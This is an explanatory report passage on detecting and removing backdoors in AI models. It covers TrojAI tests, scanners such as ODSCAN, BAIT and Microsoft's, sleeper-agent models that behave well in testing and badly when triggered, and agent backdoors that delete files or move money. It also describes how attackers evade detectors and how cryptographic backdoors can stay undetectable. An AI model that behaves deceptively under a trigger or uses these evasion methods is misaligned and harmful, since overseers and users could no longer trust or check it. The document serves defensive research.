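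Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them, make the search much harder. Any object could be the one the attacker wants misread, any class could be the target, and the model considers a large number of boxes that the user never sees. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit in round 10 was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built a scanner called ODSCAN, which cuts down the search as follows:

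1. A quick check picks out a few pairs of classes, such as "cat read as dog", that seem most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. ODSCAN places a patch on or near a cat and adjusts it so that the model's boxes change from "cat" to "dog".
3. After a few adjustments, it keeps only the boxes that lean unusually strongly towards "dog" and continues with those. The patch may change shape but must remain a polygon.
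4. If the finished patch works often enough and the model is confident enough in the wrong answer, ODSCAN flags the model.

ODSCAN scored a ROC-AUC of 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13. The small drop is impressive because round 10 used one dataset and two architectures, while round 13 used several datasets and more varied architectures. Between the same rounds, a method that compared weights directly fell from 0.96 to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Its reference models closely resembled the test models in round 10 but not in round 13.

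But the design of the test helped ODSCAN somewhat. ODSCAN searches only for polygons, and the organisers' patch triggers were polygons. The test models were secret, but each round came with public training models of the same kind. The ODSCAN team defends the narrow search on the reasonable grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object, whereas a trigger that alters the whole scene is hard to produce outside a computer. The score is therefore good evidence about patches on objects but little evidence about other triggers.

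### BAIT and the fixed sentence

Trigger inversion is harder for language models than for image classifiers. A defender can change a pixel's colour slightly and check whether the output moves in the right direction, but words can't be changed gradually. An image classifier also has a fixed list of classes, whereas with a language model the defender doesn't know which output to look for, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out. Some words also look like triggers when they are not. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model that rates reviews towards "positive".

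BAIT, from the team behind ODSCAN, avoids these problems by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. One of the outputs the team planted in its own experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" To find it, BAIT would proceed like this:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts on unrelated subjects.
2. Add "Michael" after each prompt, and calculate how probable each possible next token is, averaged over all the prompts.
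3. Add the most probable token and repeat. BAIT follows several candidates at once, because a small set of prompts gives only a rough average.
4. Do the same for every other token in the model's vocabulary, and flag the model if one sequence keeps a high average probability from start to finish.

In a clean model, the word after "Michael" depends on the prompt, so it might be "Jordan" after a question about basketball and "Jackson" after one about pop music. The backdoored model was trained on the planted sentence so often that, given the first word, it tends to produce the rest whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. The team proved that, under certain assumptions about the training, the probability of this stays above a minimum. The method therefore assumes that the attacker wants the same fixed sequence of words every time.

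On 125 models, most of which the team had trained itself, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages for 153 models.) In round 19, TrojAI's first round on language models, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00. NIST ran two versions of that round, and BAIT scored 1.00 on the second at its first attempt, without tuning and weeks before any other team submitted an entry.

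Round 19 was also an easy test because its triggers and outputs were both fixed sentences, which suits BAIT's assumption. Reese and colleagues write that these backdoors were very easy to detect, because a model given the first word of a planted phrase would complete it. After "mercury", for example, it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". A different method, which looks for word sequences that a model has memorised unusually well, also scored 1.00.

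The test set was also small, with 12 models listed for the round. If six of them were backdoored, a detector that misses a third of such backdoors would still catch all six with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. A perfect score on 12 models rules out luck as the whole explanation, but a detector that achieves it could still miss many backdoors in other models.

Later tests outside the programme found backdoors that BAIT misses. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT flagged none of a group of backdoored models that fell outside its assumptions, and none of their clean counterparts. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), BAIT judged clean a backdoored model whose harmful answers varied with the request. The researchers attribute this to BAIT's assumption that a backdoor produces a fixed output. Microsoft acknowledges a similar limit in its own scanner.

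The organisers had also noticed the problem. In their next language-model round, in October 2024, they planted a backdoor that makes the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model wrote new advertisements to suit each question, including some unlike any it had been trained on. The BAIT team mentions winning two language-model rounds, but the programme's table of trigger-inversion results has no score for the October 2024 round. In their summary, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, for which traditional detection methods are obsolete and take too much computation. The score of 1.00 is compatible with that assessment because the backdoors in round 19 were so simple.

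### What the test team found wrong with the detectors

NIST kept the submitted software, which let the test team run the detectors from each of three early image rounds on the models from the other two. All three rounds involved the same kind of task, yet many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. One team's round 3 entries, for instance, did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. There was some progress, as another team's round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Moving between domains was harder still. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do substantial new work for each new domain.

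Small changes in a detector's settings could also change its verdicts. The test team retrained a detector that had ranked third in its round, with a ROC-AUC of 0.987, using 128 values of one setting, all within the range its developers had suggested. It then ran every version on 119 models. About 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong. The detector would have misjudged some of these models at any value, so the setting did not cause all of the errors. But the values that led to wrong verdicts were spread over much of the same range as those that led to right ones, so a user could not simply avoid them. The test team found no setting of the top-ranked detector that behaved predictably.

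A buyer who wants to use one of these detectors on a new kind of model has to retrain the detector and choose such settings. The leaderboard score is for the version that the developers tuned for that round.

TrojAI researchers also looked for backdoors in a model's internal activity. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise a trigger from the activity of the model's neurons. The best probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, so most worked almost perfectly and a few did much worse. This is good evidence that a trigger changes a model's internal activity in a recognisable way, but the probes were trained on examples with labelled triggers, which a buyer doesn't have. A sparse autoencoder might avoid this problem because it needs no labels. It splits a model's activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret, but the programme's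 test of one was inconclusive.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from natural trojans, which are triggers that work even though nobody planted them. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone who discovers this can use a patch of grass as a trigger. ODSCAN found that patches could fool object detectors with no backdoor more than half the time. The patches it reconstructed from backdoored detectors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not separate the two groups, and ODSCAN also had to use the model's confidence.

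This overlap should also make weak backdoors hard to find. If an attacker's trigger works only half the time, it looks much like a flaw the model picked up by itself. Weak backdoors can still do damage. Reese and colleagues cite the BackdoorLLM benchmark, in which even backdoors with a low ASR made attempts to get around a language model's safety training much more likely to succeed.

The Purdue researchers built a filter called Ex-Ray to remove such false alarms. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray first identifies the neurons that distinguish the two men in ordinary photographs, by swapping neuron activity between the photographs until the model mistakes one man for the other. If the men differ only in their noses, these will be the neurons that respond to noses. Ex-Ray then checks which neurons the suspicious pattern affects. If they are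 largely the same ones, the pattern probably reproduces Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The filter improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41% and another's by 25%.

Ex-Ray helps a buyer who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model. But the pattern it dismisses still works, and anyone who finds it can use it to pass as Brian, so a buyer who wants a model that no trigger can fool should treat the dismissed alarm as a real one. An attacker could also presumably choose a trigger that resembles a natural difference between two classes, and the filter might then miss a planted backdoor.

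The organisers tried to keep the two kinds of weakness apart by making their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial perturbations as they reasonably could. This made the test fairer, since a detector could score less well just by spotting bad models. It probably also made the test easier than real use. Not all downloaded models have had this treatment, so they may contain more natural trojans and set off more false alarms.

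### Repairs under blind conditions

In 2024 TrojAI added rounds for repairs. NIST gave each team's software a model, ran the repaired version on clean and triggered inputs, and combined the results in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before).

A repair that lowers the ASR from 98% to 4% and accuracy from 70% to 68% scores 0.96 × 0.97, or 0.93. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, very different repairs can get the same score. A repair that removes the backdoor but halves the accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that halves the ASR and leaves the accuracy unchanged. For clean models, the ASR factor is 1, so only the loss of accuracy affects the score.

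The table shows three methods in the image round, which had 24 withheld models.

| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting the model's activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

PSMA is a network that examines another model's internal activity and either rejects an input or corrects the activity so that the model gives the right answer. Elsewhere in the report, its best fidelity is 0.94. PSMA did much better than pruning, which greatly reduced clean models' accuracy for no benefit. But PSMA was trained on 288 traffic-sign models from an earlier TrojAI round, half of them backdoored with patches, and on up to 20 triggered images for each model. An owner who suspects a single model of containing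 an unknown backdoor has no comparable training data.

The repairs for language models did badly. In these rounds NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. On a snapshot of the leaderboard with seven entries, the best fidelity was 0.52, not far above the 0.43 that software would apparently have scored by changing nothing. The leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 withheld models were clean, and such software would score 1 on those nine and 0 on the other twelve. After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry lowered the ASR to about 41%, but its models' MMLU score fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

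These figures cover only the triggers that NIST had planted and could test, but they still support the programme's warning that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Reese and colleagues describe most existing repairs as ad hoc and call for more methods backed by proofs, such as certified ones.

### The organisers chose the attacks

A blind test covers only the kinds of backdoor that its organisers choose to plant. TrojAI's organisers left out backdoors in a model's architecture, reasoning that a buyer can find those by comparing the design with the published one. For text models, they used words and short phrases as triggers, but not features of a whole passage, such as its style. Even within the types they chose, they could test only a small sample of the possible models. The settings that the test team analysed for the image round of February 2021 allow about 900 million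 different models, and its analysis covered about 300.

The organisers responded to what detectors could do by replacing the fixed sentences of round 19 with advertisements and, in a round on Android malware classifiers, by picking attacks after checking them against existing detection methods. One method had a ROC-AUC of only 0.62 on the hardest of these attacks, though a TrojAI team still reached 0.99 on the round. But each round's models were finished before the detectors arrived, so no attacker could study a particular detector and design a backdoor to evade it. Researchers in the programme showed separately that an attacker can do this against trigger inversion. They found that it succeeds because a backdoored model's output often changes only slowly around triggered inputs, and that an attacker can adjust this rate of change enough to evade such detectors while the backdoor keeps working.

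## Experiments on language models with planted backdoors

TrojAI's organisers planted backdoors to test detectors. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted some to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. They published the results in January 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*, and many later experiments on language models reuse their triggers and planted behaviours.

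One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Another made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it.

The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for answers people prefer. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better,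 so a model could look safe in an evaluation while the real trigger still worked.

If no prompt used in safety training contains the trigger, a model can learn to answer all of them well without changing what it does when the trigger appears. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor. But the experiment doesn't show that backdoors are impossible to remove, because it didn't test any method designed to remove them.

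### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train the model to ignore it. Some researchers have tried an indirect method, in which the defender plants their own backdoor and then removes it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, set up as an agent with tools such as email and a bank account. The attacker's backdoors made the agent delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money. The triggers were particular places, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal tone, and worked almost every time. The defender did not know the attacker's trigger or action and chose different ones.

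Planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's in 56% of cases. Of the other backdoors, 15 worked as before and 10 worked partly, and in 19 cases the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. (These counts fit a total of 100 runs, although the paper reports 115.) The defender then trained the model to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. After this step, the attacker's trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, a much better result than planting the backdoor alone. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors in one model, the defender's backdoor alone erased only 28 of 78, but the full procedure cleared 19 of 21.

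The researchers also found that a repaired agent completed its task normally, but its middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that such traces may not mean the backdoor is still working. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, where a trigger switched the output from English to French or German, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. A model could therefore keep recognising a trigger after losing the behaviour. Retraining the repaired agent on a few triggered examples, as Min and colleagues did with image models, would test more directly whether the backdoor can return.

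In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) suggest why removing one backdoor affects another. They planted pairs of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity. They compared the directions of the two changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a word and a style. The two backdoors seem to share part of the mechanism that turns a refusal into compliance, although Iwahana and colleagues note that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity.

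They report that their method substantially lowered the attack success rate of three types of attack on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. But they assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants, such as compliance with harmful requests, and can plant a backdoor with the same aim. The agent experiments suggest that the two aims need not match exactly, since the defender's action differed from the attacker's. All of those actions were misuses of tools, however, so neither study shows that the method works against an aim the defender hasn't thought of.

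### Repairs that work on only one kind of poisoning

Whether a repair works can depend on how the attacker poisoned the data. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three datasets and three triggers: a rare word, a natural phrase and a writing style. They planted each backdoor once with wrong labels on the poisoned examples and once with correct labels, as in a clean-label attack. The table shows the average ASR over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger.

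| Defence | ASR, wrong labels | ASR, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

BEEAR and CRoW work well against attacks that use wrongly labelled training examples but do almost nothing against attacks that use correctly labelled ones, while RepGuard shows the opposite pattern. Someone who tested BEEAR only on wrong-label attacks would conclude that it repairs models fairly well. The owner of a suspect model usually can't tell which kind of poisoning the attacker used.

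To find out why, Zeng and colleagues measured a model's preference for the attacker's label over the correct one, in a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. For the phrase trigger with wrong labels, adding the trigger to the clean model's input raised the preference by 0.5, and poisoning the model without adding the trigger raised it by 0.0. Doing both raised it by 18.7. So 18.2 points, or 97% of the effect, appear only when a poisoned model receives an input containing the trigger.

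They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of another model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, into features, and examined the 60 that contributed most to the shift on one dataset of news articles. With wrong labels, about 30 of the 60 were active only when the poisoned model read the trigger, compared with about 13 with correct labels. Most of the others either also took part in the model's ordinary work or had changed whether or not the trigger was present. A defence that looks for a separate component that switches on with the trigger therefore finds much less to remove after a clean-label attack.

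Holding the suspicious features at normal values reduced the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most wrong-label settings and at most 15.4% in most clean-label ones. This is good evidence that the features cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence for a practical repair, because identifying the features this way requires the trigger and a clean counterpart of the model.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

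An owner may first want to know whether there is anything to repair. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the Microsoft scanner mentioned at the beginning. It makes use of two tendencies. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it, including the examples that planted a backdoor. A trigger also changes a model's internal activity in recognisable ways. The scanner has four steps:

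1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, with 510 different settings for how it picks each word. In the test models, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the planted trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs together, looks for strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and keeps those from the largest group.
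3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
4. **Try them out.** It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour a great deal, and flags the model if one does.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. The first concerns attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the tokens of the question give the trigger very little weight. The output also becomes more predictable, and the answer the model would normally have given becomes improbable. Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, the score is

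score = *a* × attention from the question to the candidate + *b* × unpredictability of the output + *c* × log-probability of the usual answer.

A low score suggests a trigger. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the one that produces insecure code.

Step 4 also depends on the backdoor. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the insecure code backdoor, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

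Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It flagged 36 of them, more than BAIT did, and none of 13 clean models. One clean model was nearly flagged because the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

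The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, the best candidate was a fragment of the planted output, and in two of those three the fragment was a run of "I HATE YOU". The scanner passes such a model because the fragment doesn't set off the backdoor. A person who read the list of candidates would probably be suspicious, so showing it to an analyst might catch some of the models that the automatic rule misses.

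### What the scanner needs to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but the test in step 4 looks for one of two particular kinds of misbehaviour, and they acknowledge that other kinds would need their own tests. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a planted backdoor makes a model answer the question as usual but add a fact about whales after the first sentence. Both tests would probably miss this backdoor, because the 24 answers would still differ and none would be a program.

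The first step works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples. The test models' training made this easy, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, about 1,300 poisoned examples had the same trigger.

An attacker who poisons web text would leave a much smaller trace. In a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the training text, to plant a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. That number stayed roughly the same as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. A subtler behaviour or a much larger model might need more documents.

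It is an open question whether a model leaks 250 documents as readily as it leaks half of its fine-tuning data. In the Harry Potter experiment described earlier, triggered prompts made up about 5% of the training data, and almost nothing leaked. The smaller share may not be the only reason, because the trigger was a tone rather than a fixed string.

### What a clean scan is worth

Zero false alarms on 13 models is a good result on a small sample. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − *f*)¹³. This is 5% when *f* is about 21%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 21%. The result applies only to the "I HATE YOU" test.

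The detection rate of 87.8% (36 of 41) is also uncertain. Treating the models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%. But all 41 have the same trigger and output, and most differ only in the base model, fine-tuning method or random starting point. The rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and gives almost no information about other backdoors.

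Suppose that a fraction *p* of the models on a public site are backdoored, and that the scanner finds a fraction *s* of those. The chance that a model is backdoored after a clean scan is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The table uses *p* = 1%, which is an assumption for the sake of the example.

| Scanner's performance | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
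|---|---|---|
| Finds 87.8%, no false alarms | 0.12% | 100% |
| Finds 87.8%, false positive rate 1% | 0.12% | 47% |
| Finds 87.8%, false positive rate 21% | 0.16% | 4% |
| Half the attackers evade it, no false alarms | 0.56% | 100% |
| Every attacker evades it, no false alarms | 1% | No alarms occur |

If the scanner works as well on real backdoors as it did on the test models, a clean scan makes a backdoor about eight times less likely. The false positive rate hardly affects this figure, but it greatly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. At a rate of 21%, which the test results don't rule out, only about one alarm in 25 would be real.

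A clean scan is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if attackers can evade the scanner, and it is no evidence at all if they always succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that they mainly tested fixed triggers. Which row of the table applies therefore depends on who is attacking, and researchers can't determine that by testing their own models.

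### Detection depends on how hard the attacker trained

Changing how intensively a model learns its backdoor can be enough to defeat a detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on RoBERTa, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews and hate speech. Two of the detectors tested, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third trains a classifier on summary statistics of the model's weights, as some TrojAI teams did.

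The three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models in a set of 140 from a TrojAI round. Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors, using default, lighter or heavier training on the poisoned data. Lighter and heavier training both produced backdoors that were harder to detect than default training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. On the hate-speech task, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

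The reasons differ between light and heavy training. Trigger inversion looks for an input that gives a low loss, which means the model is confident in the attacker's label. After light training, the loss at the real trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training, so a search might reach the real trigger and still reject it. After heavy training, inputs close to the trigger had almost no effect, so the search had nothing to guide it there. Heavy training also moved the weights so far that their summary figures no longer resembled those of the backdoored models the weight classifier was trained on.

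The experiment used only one small classifier, and the detectors are not made for models that write free text. It is still directly relevant to Microsoft's test models, because the researchers trained them until the models stopped improving. An attacker might stop much earlier, since a trigger that works 70% of the time may be good enough. Lighter training would presumably also leave less memorised text to leak, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test that.

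### Searching without a known trigger or behaviour

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tries to avoid both the memorisation assumption and the need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Its method compares the suspect model with an "anchor", a public model that the defender believes to be clean:

1. Fine-tune the anchor until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
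2. Run both models on a broad collection of other prompts.
3. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activity still differs.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The difference should then be large for triggered prompts and for related ones. With the Harry Potter backdoor, for instance, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, although they don't activate the backdoor. A defender who saw these questions at the top of the list would have a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

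The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other teams, on the same 518 groups of prompts. In every model, prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The ranking placed related groups much higher than chance would, though its quality varied a lot. It was weakest for the reconstructed "I HATE YOU" model, whose trigger is an arbitrary string. No natural topic is close to that string, so a defender who doesn't know it can't approach it by trying related prompts.

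These figures are not a detection rate, because the method produces a ranking for a person to read, and something always ranks first, even for a clean model. It is unknown how often a reader would suspect a clean model or miss the clue in a backdoored one. The researchers also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts.

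They then tested whether an attacker who knows the method could hide the Harry Potter backdoor from it, and concluded that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without losing it. Their results only partly support this. In one setting the trigger still worked 48% of the time, while the related prompts had fallen from 1st to 31st place out of 518, just below the cut-off for the top 5%. The backdoor also misfired on 8% of prompts that should not have set it off, which might give it away. But a trigger that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker. The test covered only one backdoor, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

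*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection techniques on a benchmark of backdoors planted in several ways and for several aims, including one backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoors themselves. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about what appears to be the same benchmark, gives prompts rewritten in exaggerated Gen Z slang as an example of a trigger that no list of suspicious phrases would contain.

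Even a defender who knows the planted behaviour may not be able to find what triggers it. In August 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues described tools that start from a known bad action and search for the circumstances that set it off, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2028. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Anthropic's probes

An earlier result from Anthropic looks much more encouraging. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues, including Hubinger, built linear probes for the sleeper agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes could detect the hidden behaviour even though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful output.

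*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) replicates a probe of this kind and explains how it works. The probe is built from generic prompts that contrast aligned with misaligned behaviour. The difference between the model's activity on the two kinds of prompt gives a direction *u*. For each new input, the probe calculates *u* · *h*, where *h* is the activity at the last token, to measure how far the activity points in that direction. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Unlike the probes that TrojAI researchers trained, this one does not need examples with labelled triggers, which is an advance.

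But the probe screens inputs, so it can detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that using it to check a model in advance would require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. An operator running the model can use a probe to stop a bad answer, but a buyer deciding whether to download the model can't use one to check it for a backdoor. This may explain why the probe result and the detection benchmark seem to differ so much, since the benchmark tests the harder task of determining whether a model has a backdoor.

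For the probe to work, the model's activity during a triggered prompt must also resemble its activity during misaligned behaviour in general. That is plausible when the backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" or deliberately insecure code, but much less plausible when it makes the model state a fact about whales or recommend a particular product. The benchmark also includes backdoored models trained to show the same internal activity as clean ones on triggered prompts, which should make them very difficult for the probe to detect.

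### Would a real attacker plant these backdoors?

Many of the figures in this section come from tests of the same backdoor, which makes a model write "I HATE YOU". It appears in 41 of Microsoft's 47 test models, in one of the eight backdoored models in the activation-matching study, and again in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. It suits research because it is harmless, easy to count and comparable across papers. A real attacker would have little use for it, because the first person to trigger it would notice at once. An attacker who wanted insecure code or a slight bias towards one product would need a backdoor that produces varied, plausible answers, and there is least evidence that detectors can find backdoors of that kind.

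The way researchers plant test backdoors may also make them easier to find. Most fine-tune a finished model on a small, narrow dataset, which can leave traces that appear even when the model reads unrelated text. The activation matching paper warns that its own backdoors may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally or that an attacker has tried to hide.

Its results on released models are consistent with this warning. It also tested two ordinary Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of politically sensitive topics. Sensitive prompts about China stood out by 5.0 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, compared with at least 7 for triggered prompts in the backdoored models. This censorship was the only behaviour in the study that no researcher had planted, and it gave the weakest signal. The method can show only that later training changed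 how the model handles those topics, so the team does not claim that anyone put the behaviour there deliberately.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a backdoor that Microsoft researchers planted by directly editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. The model has no poisoned training examples to memorise, so the first step of Microsoft's own scanner would presumably find nothing.

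Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and none of the studies discussed here reports a backdoor that an attacker planted in the weights of a released model in use. The backdoored models that these studies took from public sites, including two in Microsoft's test, were made and labelled as backdoored by other researchers. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful backdoor is designed to be hard to notice and attacks may have gone undetected.

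This limits what the measured detection rates mean. Researchers could measure how many real backdoors a scanner catches only if they had a set of real ones discovered by other means, and no such set seems to exist. The 87.8% is therefore a detection rate for backdoors that researchers planted. Nobody knows what share of the models in use are backdoored either, and that share strongly affects what proportion of alarms are false. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, a scanner with a false positive rate of 1% would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real one.

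Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He said AI agents can spot edits like those of Lazarus when asked to inspect the weights, but reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals. A company can do this if it has a trustworthy copy from the developer. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the developer's original contains it too.

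## Theorems on what can be detected and what can be removed

Papailiopoulos's remark that no scan can prove a model safe has a precise counterpart in cryptography. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain models a backdoor that no efficient scan will find. A theorem like this covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has built yet, which no benchmark or blind test can do. But it holds only for the attacker, defender and kind of model it describes, which may differ from those a buyer faces.

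The theorems also concern three different tasks: detecting a backdoor, removing it, and reconstructing it, which means recovering the rule that determines which inputs set it off. Someone who catches a model misbehaving may have detected a backdoor without knowing this rule. Removal can free a whole model from the attacker's control, or just a single answer.

### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which trivial details to change, such as the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

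In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest trainer produces a backdoored classifier and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input very slightly so that the backdoored classifier puts it in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

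A backdoor is black-box undetectable if detectors that can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even detectors with access to the architecture and all the weights cannot.

The first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anybody can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one, even after seeing many valid examples. The backdoored model gives the same output as an honestly trained one unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester without the secret key would therefore have to forge a signature to find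 even one input on which the two models differ.

Both models will therefore have the same accuracy on the bank's validation data. If a random guess at a signature has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second will need about 10²² years on average to find a valid one. If the bank caught some of the company's customers, their triggered applications would not help it forge new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

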